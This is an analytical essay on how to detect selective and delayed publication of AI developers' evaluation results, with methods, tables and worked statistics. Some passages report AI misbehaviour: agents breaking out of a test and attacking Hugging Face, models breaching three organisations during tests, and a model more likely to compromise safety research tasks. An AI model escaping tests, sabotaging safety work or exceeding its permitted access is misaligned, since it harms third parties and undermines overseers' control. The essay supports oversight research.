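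Rivals' cards are the weakest source for this list. After reading two of Anthropic's much longer cards, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's "stingy". Anthropic's cards could add dozens of rows to a list for an OpenAI model, many of them for tests that OpenAI never considered running. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, internal or external, according to a comparison sheet from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that grades AI companies on safety. A list for that model could wrongly include them if it were based on Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks.

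### A matrix for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The analyst can then turn the list into a table with evaluations as rows and releases as columns. Each cell records whether the developer published a result, mentioned the evaluation without giving a result, or did not mention it.

The example below covers ten evaluations of two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra. The July column comes from Sol's launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and the September columns come from Astra's launch page and system card. Sol has two columns, both for the July version, because OpenAI reported its results when it launched and again when comparing it with Astra.

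| Evaluation | GPT-5.6 Sol, in July | GPT-5.6 Sol, in September | GPT-6 Astra, in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Result: 94.6% | Result: 94.6% | Result: 96.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | Result: 83.0% | Result: 83.0% | Result: 97.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Result: 64.6% | Absent | Absent |
| Toolathlon (use of software tools) | Result: 58.0% | Absent | Absent |
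| MMMU Pro (questions about images, no tools) | Result: 83.0% | Absent | Absent |
| Capture-the-Flag (hacking puzzles) | Result: 96.7% | Absent | Mentioned, no result |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering of software) | Absent | Result: 55.9% | Result: 88.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (computer use) | Absent | Result: 76.9% | Result: 92.7% |
| Impossible ExploitGym (alignment) | Absent | Mentioned, no result | Result: 100.0% |
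| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions, with tools) | Absent | Mentioned, no result | Result: 57.2% |

Some rows are more useful than others. SRE-Bench is on the list only because OpenAI published Astra's score on it, so the analyst learns nothing from finding Astra's result there. The July page is a better list for Astra because OpenAI chose those tests for a different model two months earlier.

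The July tables cover 34 evaluations if we count variants of a test as one and leave out an index that OpenAI computes from other tests. OpenAI published Astra results for 24 of them, some in newer versions and four only in the system card. It retired Capture-the-Flag because models had become too good at it. The other nine are missing from Astra's launch tables, and OpenAI gives no reason there.

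In July, Sol trailed a rival on four of the nine tests that OpenAI later dropped (44%): SWE-Bench Pro, Toolathlon, GraphWalks (which tests work with very long inputs) and GDPval-AA (professional tasks). The gap on SWE-Bench Pro was large, with 64.6% for Sol and 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sol led on the other five. Of the evaluations that OpenAI kept, 16 had a rival's score in July, and Sol trailed on four of those (25%). The difference is consistent with OpenAI dropping tests on which it was losing, but chance could easily produce it with numbers this small. These are also Sol's results, and nothing on the launch pages establishes that OpenAI ran the nine tests on Astra.

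### The missing score on Humanity's Last Exam

The September launch table has 40 rows, and Sol has a score in all but two, Humanity's Last Exam and Impossible ExploitGym. OpenAI explains some of the table's other blanks. For example, OpenAI says in a footnote that Anthropic's Fable models have no scores on three life-science tests because they refuse most of the questions. No footnote explains either of Sol's blanks.

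The blank for Humanity's Last Exam is somewhat suspicious. OpenAI had tested Sol on other benchmarks missing from the July page, including SRE-Bench and ScreenSpot-Pro, so it was clearly willing to add results for the older model. If Sol had scored above 57.2%, the row would have shown the new flagship doing worse than its predecessor.

But the row is already unflattering to OpenAI, because all three Anthropic models listed in it beat Astra, by between 6.4 and 7.8 percentage points. If OpenAI had wanted to hide a bad result, it could have deleted the whole row. The July page has no scores on this test for any model, which is consistent with OpenAI either never running the test on Sol or running it and disliking the result.

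Sol's run on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore an expected evaluation, and the blank is not evidence that OpenAI withheld a score. OpenAI's July page gives Sol a score of 58.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which included Humanity's Last Exam when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. If the version used for Sol still included it, then Artificial Analysis has tested Sol on it. That outside test, possibly run under different conditions, would give the analyst a score to compare with Astra's, but it would not establish that OpenAI ran its own.

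### What comparisons of system cards have found

Several groups have compared what developers publish, but none started from a list of evaluations known to have been run. The simplest comparison is whether each developer's report covers a subject at all. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute made this comparison for eight companies across four risk areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, and scheming or misaligned behaviour. It marked 15 of the 32 combinations of company and area "Not Mentioned", all of them for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

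In the Llama 4 model card, Meta states that experts designed evaluations of whether the model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it doesn't disclose their scope or method. Meta's matrix entry for biology and chemistry would therefore be a confirmed evaluation mentioned without a result, rather than a blank.

A report can cover a subject and still leave out half of the evidence. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI looked for test results from before and after developers added safeguards to seven systems. Results from before show what a model could do if somebody got around the safeguards, and results from after show whether the safeguards work. Only OpenAI's o1 had both. Anthropic had published only results from before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only results from after for Gemini 1.5.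 For Llama 3.1, Meta offered a sentence saying it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious actors could do.

Tests with and without safeguards should have separate rows. The models discussed here are old, but the distinction still matters. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures. If it had published only the lower one, readers would have wrongly concluded that the model was below the warning level.

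In the most detailed comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM standard to assess how the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro described chemical and biological benchmark evaluations. For most evaluations, two of the three independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partially or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

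At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and eight of those in full. Reporting on individual evaluations was much worse. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of questions on biological risks. Anthropic's best-reported evaluation met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have refuted the developer's conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

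Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

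Other comparisons follow developers over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on subjects that range from training data to economic impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, whose creators revised the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Adding companies can't explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 or Mistral from 55 to 18, though the new criteria might. A company's total score is weak evidence about its evaluations, because so much of it depends on other subjects.

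Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* comes closer to the matrix. The Norwegian research institute compared the 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data, which only a comparison with earlier cards could reveal. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Simula criticised Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic did publish the result. Simula also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about test contamination.

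All of these projects measure gaps in reporting by comparing published documents with a standard, a rival's documents or an earlier card. These comparisons cannot establish that a particular unreported result exists. DeepSeek would get the same "Not Mentioned" for cyberattacks whether it had run no tests or had withheld alarming results.

The scores can reward selective reporting. Suppose two companies each run ten tests. One publishes only its five good results, in full detail, and the other publishes all ten in less detail. The first could score better on a standard like STREAM, which assesses how well developers describe the tests they report.

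### Estimating what the list misses

Even a careful list will be incomplete. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If two-thirds of a later catch carry marks, she infers that the first catch contained about two-thirds of the fish in the lake.

Now suppose that one source names 40 evaluations of a model, another names 30, and 20 appear in both. The first source contains 20 of the second's 30, or two-thirds. If it also contains two-thirds of all the evaluations, there must be 40 ÷ 2/3 = 60. In general,

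N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where N is the total number of evaluations, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each source names, and m is the number they share. Here that gives (40 × 30) / 20 = 60. The analyst has seen 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different evaluations, so she has probably missed about ten. The estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 50, meaning that she has missed nothing, to about 70.

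This calculation should include only confirmed evaluations. Expected ones may never have been run, so counting them could inflate the total.

The method also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an evaluation named in one is no more likely than any other to be named in the second. This will often be false for AI. For example, a journalist may learn about tests from the outside evaluator whose report is the analyst's other source. If the developer ran 100 evaluations, two independent sources naming 40 and 30 of them would share about 12, because the second would include 30% of the first's 40. The formula would then give (40 × 30) / 12 = 100, which is correct. If the journalist instead relies on the evaluator's report, the overlap might be 20, which would make the first source look more complete than it is and lower the estimate to 60.

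The estimate can be too low even if neither source copies from the other, because some evaluations are much easier to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 evaluations are famous benchmarks, each with an 80% chance of appearing in each source, and the other 50 are obscure internal tests with a 20% chance. Each source will list about 40 famous and 10 obscure tests, and about 32 of the famous ones and 2 of the obscure ones will appear in both. The formula gives (50 × 50) / 34, or about 74, and most of the tests missing from both sources are obscure.

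Some problems make the estimate too high. SecureBio tests biology and Irregular tests hacking, so their lists may hardly overlap even if each is complete in its own field. The formula would then give a total that is far too high. Inconsistent names also raise the estimate. Developers' reports refer to SecureBio's virology test as VMQA, VCT or "multimodal troubleshooting virology". If the analyst fails to match 5 of the 20 shared evaluations, the overlap drops to 15 and the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

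A third source helps to detect these problems, because the analyst can make a separate estimate from each pair of sources. If one pair gives a much lower total than the others, those two sources probably depend on each other. But adding sources doesn't help with evaluations that can't appear in any of them, such as an internal test that nobody outside the developer hears of. The estimate omits these evaluations.

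## Asking developers and evaluators about unpublished results

Interviewers can sometimes learn about undocumented evaluations by asking the people who ran them, as Misakian and Bero did for studies of passive smoking. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, comes closest to doing this for AI. It combines a survey of published reports with interviews.

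### The closest existing study

Reuel and colleagues read 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. In autumn 2025 they also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations. They studied social impact, which they divided into seven topics: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They left out reports on dangers such as biological weapons.

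Reuel and colleagues scored reports on each topic from 0 to 3. A report got 0 for not mentioning an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Part of this gap is probably because the researchers searched for outside work topic by topic, so they found papers that had something to report, whereas a developer's release report scored 0 on every topic it left out. As with the comparisons of system cards, a low score isn't evidence of withheld results.

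Developers' reporting has become less detailed over time. Meta described its bias evaluations well for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for the latest release in the study. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. The decline isn't uniform, since the average for bias in that last quarter was 1.09, its highest since early 2023.

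Interviewees suggested some reasons for the gaps. One person at a for-profit company said about environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that bias gets reasonable attention but, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Both remarks suggest selective reporting, although the first is about companies in general and may not be first-hand. A third interviewee complained that good tests don't exist for most of these topics, which would explain missing evaluations rather than missing results.

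Reuel and colleagues did not count unpublished evaluations or compare their results with published ones, so the study does not replicate Misakian and Bero's. Their interview guide does include the right question, which is whether the organisation had run evaluations it did not report and, if so, which ones and why. But interviewers could skip that part of the guide, and three of the ten interviewees worked at universities or a civil-society group, so they probably could not have answered the question for a developer.

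### What staff have said about withheld research

Some current and former employees have informally described unpublished work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, collects accounts from three companies up to mid-2025. Calvin French-Owen, who wrote about his time at OpenAI, said that most of its safety work isn't published. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, replied that most of its research relevant to that risk is published, but said his experience might not be typical.

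According to a Financial Times report summarised in the essay, Google DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. In the essay, two Anthropic researchers give a milder account, saying that staff are largely free to publish but weigh the benefits against the effort and sometimes the commercial cost.

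Adler's and Gao's accounts are the strongest because both men are named and describe their own experience. The two accounts conflict, but resistance to publishing may have varied between teams. The Google DeepMind accounts come closest to describing selective reporting, since whether a result was published apparently depended on how it reflected on the product, but they are anonymous and second-hand. French-Owen's remark is about how much OpenAI publishes, not which results it prefers to publish.

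All of this testimony also concerns research in general. None of it identifies an evaluation, its result and a decision to withhold that result, so an analyst could not use it to add a row to her list.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that ordinary explanations may account for most unpublished safety work. Teams prioritize using a finding over writing it up, and much safety engineering consists of small improvements that don't seem worth a paper. Some researchers worry that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave. Developers may also hold back an alarming preliminary finding until they have checked it, in case it is wrong. This would bias the published record even if nobody intended to mislead, because reassuring results wouldn't be delayed for the same reason.

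Several employees spoke out in 2026, mostly about failings other than selective reporting. Two OpenAI staff members warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring tests of the newest models, months before the company's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly, according to a New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and criticised the company's haste, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. These accounts don't establish that OpenAI withheld an evaluation. But someone who has held Robinson's job would be ideal to interview, because they would probably know which results were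 in drafts of the safety reports but not in the final versions.

### Whom to ask

Misakian and Bero started with funders. AI developers pay for many of their own evaluations, so a similar study of AI could instead start with outside evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Benchmark owners know which models they have scored, and government institutes such as UK AISI know which ones they have tested. For purely internal tests, the investigator would have to find the developer's current or former staff.

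The contact list would cover some developers better than others. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments but does not name the assessors. An investigator could partly fill this gap by asking every evaluator she can find which developers it has worked for.

### Who is free to answer

Many developers and evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's standard exit papers once also barred departing employees from disparaging the company. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI removed that clause in May 2024 and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Former staff can therefore criticise OpenAI more freely, but any duty of confidentiality is separate and normally covers information such as unpublished test scores.

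Current staff have more to lose. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during METR's own investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

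OpenAI fired three safety researchers but denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Outsiders can't tell which side is right, but either way OpenAI employees now have good reason to decline interviews about unpublished results.

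Reuters saw a contract that barred an outside evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people told Reuters that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and doesn't seek approval rights over a report's full text.

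An evaluator whose contract allows publication still depends on the developer. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer agrees to them or pays for them, so the developer controls the terms either way. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, stood by the findings in their report on the Hugging Face attack, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. An evaluator with the same worry might decline an interview even if its contract allows one.

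Researchers who have never worked for a developer can also face restrictions. Those who test models uninvited risk losing access or receiving legal threats, according to research summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Ordinary terms of service can limit what customers publish. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial AI systems by employees of the software company Iterate.ai, leaves one provider unnamed because several provider agreements restrict benchmarking.

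An interview study could understate or overstate the share of unpublished results that are unfavourable. Confidentiality agreements cover both good and bad results, but a developer will more readily give permission to discuss the good ones, so the study could miss many of the bad ones. However, people with a grievance may be keener to talk and may remember mainly the bad results. An investigator could ask each developer for a written waiver that lets staff and evaluators answer a short list of questions, and then publish the names of the developers that refused.

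### What to ask

The interviewer should ask about every evaluation of a given model within a fixed period, starting with those already on the analyst's list. If she asks only about withheld results, she will collect grievances but learn nothing about the publication rate. For each evaluation, she should fill in any details that the list lacks, such as the harness, and then find out:

- when the evaluation began and ended
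- what the team planned to treat as the main result before it ran the test
- the result, and how it compared with the developer's own threshold and the previous model
- whether, when and where the developer published the result, and whether it published all of it
- who decided this, and why
- the respondent's relationship with the developer

Knowing the planned main result lets the interviewer detect a later switch, as the protocols did for gabapentin. The last item follows *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), which recommends that evaluators disclose ties to the developer. Where possible, the interviewer should ask respondents to consult records rather than rely on memory. That could be difficult for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that their independence could be undermined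 if the developer has too much control over their notes. Such control would also leave them with little to consult a year later.

To keep the classification fair, the interviewer can record the result on one form and whether it was published on another. The names of the developer and the model are removed from the first form, and two people who took no part in the interviews apply the rule for unfavourable results using that form alone. An expert might still recognise a well-known score, so the interviewer should write "six points below the previous model" rather than the score itself. Mixed results need a separate class, since seven of them were enough to change the answer in the passive smoking study.

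### Protecting respondents

Reuel and colleagues replaced their interviewees' names with tags and published each person's type of employer, field of work and country. In a study of unpublished results, even those details could identify someone. If only five people knew about an evaluation, describing it narrows the source to those five. The investigator should therefore publish totals rather than individual evaluations, and store names separately from answers. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and developers, and an interviewer usually needs to know only whether a result crossed a threshold, not the dangerous details. Respondents should take legal advice first, because a researcher's promise of anonymity doesn't cancel a contract and whistleblower laws may not cover an interview.

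Interviewers could use a method called randomised response with people who can't risk a direct answer. Suppose the question is whether the respondent knows of an unfavourable result that a developer chose not to publish. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't reveal whether that person knows of such a result. If 26 of 40 people say yes, about 20 did so because of the coin. The other 6 are 30% of the roughly 20 who answered truthfully. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 60%. The method also counts people rather than evaluations, and several people may have the same evaluation in mind, so it can't replace the comparison of publication rates.

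### An invented example

Suppose an investigator learns of 60 evaluations, with these results:

| Result | Unpublished | Published | Share unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Favourable | 6 | 34 | 15% |

Overall, 14 of the 60 are unpublished, or 23.3%. If publication did not depend on the result, we would expect about 4.67 of the 20 unfavourable evaluations to be unpublished, rather than 8. The chi-square statistic adds up such discrepancies over the four cells:

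χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the observed number in a cell and E the expected number. Here χ² is about 4.7 and p is about 0.03.

The 25-percentage-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 49 points, and Fisher's exact test, which is often preferred for small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.05.

Suppose that some people never replied, and that they knew of five more favourable evaluations, all unpublished. The unpublished share of favourable evaluations then rises from 6 of 40 to 11 of 45 (24%), χ² falls to about 1.6, and p rises to about 0.2. Even one such evaluation would be enough to raise p slightly above 0.05. If the five unpublished evaluations were instead unfavourable, p would fall to about 0.001. The investigator can't know which evaluations the missing people would have described, so she should report how the result changes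 under assumptions like these.

The study is also small. Even if the true unpublished shares were 40% and 15%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 57% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the investigator would need about 35 unfavourable and 70 favourable evaluations. If the true shares were 30% and 15%, she would need about 87 and 174.

### Few developers and shared decisions

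Enough evaluations probably exist, since OpenAI reported 34 on a single launch page. But they come from a small number of developers, and differences between developers can look like selective reporting. The totals in the example could have arisen like this:

| Developer | Unfavourable evaluations unpublished | Favourable evaluations unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 8 of 16 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
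| All others | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
| Total | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

Combined answers from several developers can give the appearance of selective reporting even when no developer selects by result. For example, if Developer A withholds half of its evaluations regardless of the result, the others publish everything, and Developer A has most of the unfavourable results, then unfavourable results will go unpublished more often overall. The investigator can avoid this mistake by comparing the publication rates of favourable and unfavourable results within each developer and then combining the comparisons. She can still protect respondents by publishing only the combined figure.

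A second difficulty is that evaluations from one developer are not independent. If a company cancels a system card, eight results may go unpublished because of one decision. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of evaluations in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. Suppose the 60 evaluations come from 12 model releases with five evaluations each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 60 evaluations carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. Dividing χ² by 2.2 gives about 2.1, and p rises from 0.03 to about 0.15. This correction suits releases whose results are mostly good or mostly bad. If every release has a similar mix, the investigator can compare results within releases and loses much less precision.

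To support a claim about AI developers in general, an investigator needs to study enough developers, and interviewing more people at the same companies doesn't help. Suppose she studies five developers and finds that all five withhold unfavourable results more often than favourable ones. If each were equally likely to lean either way by chance, all five would lean the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. She would need six developers, all leaning the same way, to get below 0.05. For a claim about one developer, she can study that company alone, but she needs to interview enough people who know its evaluations and are free to discuss them.

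## Measuring how late results are published

Misakian and Bero found almost the same publication rate for significant and nonsignificant studies, but the nonsignificant ones took about two years longer to appear. To check an AI developer for a similar delay, an analyst needs each result's publication date, which is usually the easier one to find, and a starting date to count from, which she has to choose.

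### Choosing a starting date

The most direct way to measure the delay is to count from the day the test ended, because the developer has had the result since then. Developers seldom publish that date, but they sometimes say they finished testing before launch, which means the results are at least as old as the model's release.

The analyst could instead count from the developer's first internal use of the model. This measures how long the company relied on the model while outsiders had no test results for it. That period matters for dangers that can arise before the model has customers, such as the model exceeding its instructions on the company's own systems. The date of first internal use is rarely public either. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, its engineers were already using the model for daily tasks such as debugging, according to The Indian Express' *What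 is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, but the article gives no starting date.

Most comparisons have to measure the delay from a model's release date, because that date is public. This delay is the time outsiders could use the model without seeing its safety results. But many models have more than one release date. Google first gave Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners, then opened it to everyone on October 13, the day it published a post on the model's safety. The delay is 13 days from the first date and zero from the second. An analyst should choose one rule for which date to use, and apply it to all models, before looking at the delays.

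Counting from release also hides results that postpone or prevent a release. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set, according to a company official quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model with no release date drops out of the comparison along with its unfavourable results, much as abandoned drugs are missing from regulators' files. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. If Anthropic publishes the system card on launch day, the delay from release will be zero, even though results it already had will be six weeks older than they would have been without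 the postponement.

### Delay and the life of a model

A few weeks' delay would hardly matter for research on passive smoking, but it can cover much of the time when people are choosing an AI model. Artificial Analysis notes in *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that Meta released four Muse Spark models in five months. The first was Meta's newest version for 92 days, and its safety report is dated 20 days after launch, so customers lacked it for 22% of that period. Version 1.2 came out in August and had a successor by September 2, so the same delay would have covered at least 60% of its time as the newest version.

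The first Muse Spark also had a "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a secondary source, Meta introduced the mode in April and published a separate safety report for it on June 3. The report came up to 56 days after launch, or 61% of the 92 days, but Meta introduced the mode gradually, so many users would have waited less.

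Timing also affects comparisons between companies. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the first week of September. A developer that held back a bad result for three weeks would have kept it out of every comparison that customers and journalists made that week.

### Late safety reports in 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised its lead on common benchmarks. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that the model still had no model card on April 9. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major new models, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that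 a report was "forthcoming". Customers therefore had benchmark scores but could not see the results of Google's safety tests.

Google published a short card later that month. It told Fortune that it would release a fuller report once per model family. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

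A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had been late to publish the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool for Pro subscribers on February 2 (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025) and published the card 23 days later, on February 25. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did its safety testing before the launch. *We're in Deep Research*, an online commentary, quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who regretted the lack of a card because an earlier, weaker model was already approaching dangerous levels on some capabilities.

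The card appeared on the day OpenAI extended Deep Research to its cheaper Plus plan, according to Willison (2025). OpenAI could therefore claim that most of its subscribers had the card from their first day of access, although Pro subscribers had waited more than three weeks for it.

xAI eventually published a card for Grok 4. It was still missing on July 17, 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised its absence. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries a "last updated" date of August 20, so it first appeared somewhere between those dates. All three companies delayed the whole document, including any good news in it, so these cases show slow reporting but not a preference for publishing good results first.

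### Release and report dates in 2026

The table covers eight releases from 2026 for which both dates are reasonably clear. It counts from the day the first outsiders got access.

| Model | First outside access | Safety document | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March 10 | April 7 | 28 |
| Muse Spark | April 8 | April 28 | 20 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | July 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | August 12 | 0 |
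| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | September 2 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | By September 4 | 0 to 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | September 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 |

Some of the table's entries are more certain than others. The launch date of Grok 4.20 comes from a secondary source, AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, though one of the model's identifiers contains "0309", which fits a release around March 9. The date for xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is the one printed on the card. For Muse Spark 1.3, Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) refers to an evaluation report that Meta had published by September 4. We assume this report covers safety, as Meta's report on version 1.1 did.

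Four of the eight models had a safety document on the first day, so the median delay is zero by the rule used earlier for the Kaplan-Meier curve. Averaging the two middle values would give at most one day. The median makes reporting look more uniform than it was, because three of the eight documents took 13 to 28 days.

Each of these eight models has a safety document, so none is a censored observation. This is partly because the table includes only models with clear dates, which excludes any model without a document. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are missing because it is unclear whether either has one. If neither does, five of ten models would have had a document within two days, and the median would be at most two days. One more undocumented model would raise the median to 13 days, provided that observers had followed all three undocumented models for at least that long.

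Only 31 of the 857 Chinese models that SemiAnalysis reviewed had safety results, so the estimated share without results would probably stay far above 50%, and the median delay would be unknown.

A document's date can mislead if it shows the latest update rather than first publication. Google DeepMind's index of its model cards, *Model cards*, lists when each card was last updated. The first version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out in April 2025, but the index gives June 27, which would make the card look about three months late. The index is still good evidence that the Gemini 3.8 Flash card was on time, because a card last updated on launch day must have existed by then.

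An analyst can also miss a document. The news site Forkast reported that Grok 4.6 had no model card, but xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated the day of the launch. Either Forkast overlooked the card or xAI put it online later than its printed date, in which case the true delay is more than zero. An archived copy of xAI's website could show which happened. OpenAI put its safety information on two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card, so an analyst looking for separate cards would wrongly count both models as undocumented.

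Claude Fable 5.1 presumably has a system card, because it appears in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of trading cards based on developers' own documents. The set doesn't include publication dates, so the analyst would need Anthropic's original document to add a row for the model.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

A developer has a benchmark score as soon as the test ends, but a test can also have consequences that nobody planned to measure, and the developer may not notice them for months. The total delay in reporting them is the time the developer takes to notice them plus the time it then takes to tell the public. Only the second period can involve selective reporting, though a long first period suggests the developer was monitoring its tests poorly.

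On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. The public may therefore have learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened. Anthropic might have found the breaches in late July and disclosed them within days, or found them in April and waited until July 30 to disclose them. CBS News reports the disclosure but not the date of discovery, and without it an analyst can't tell late discovery from late disclosure.

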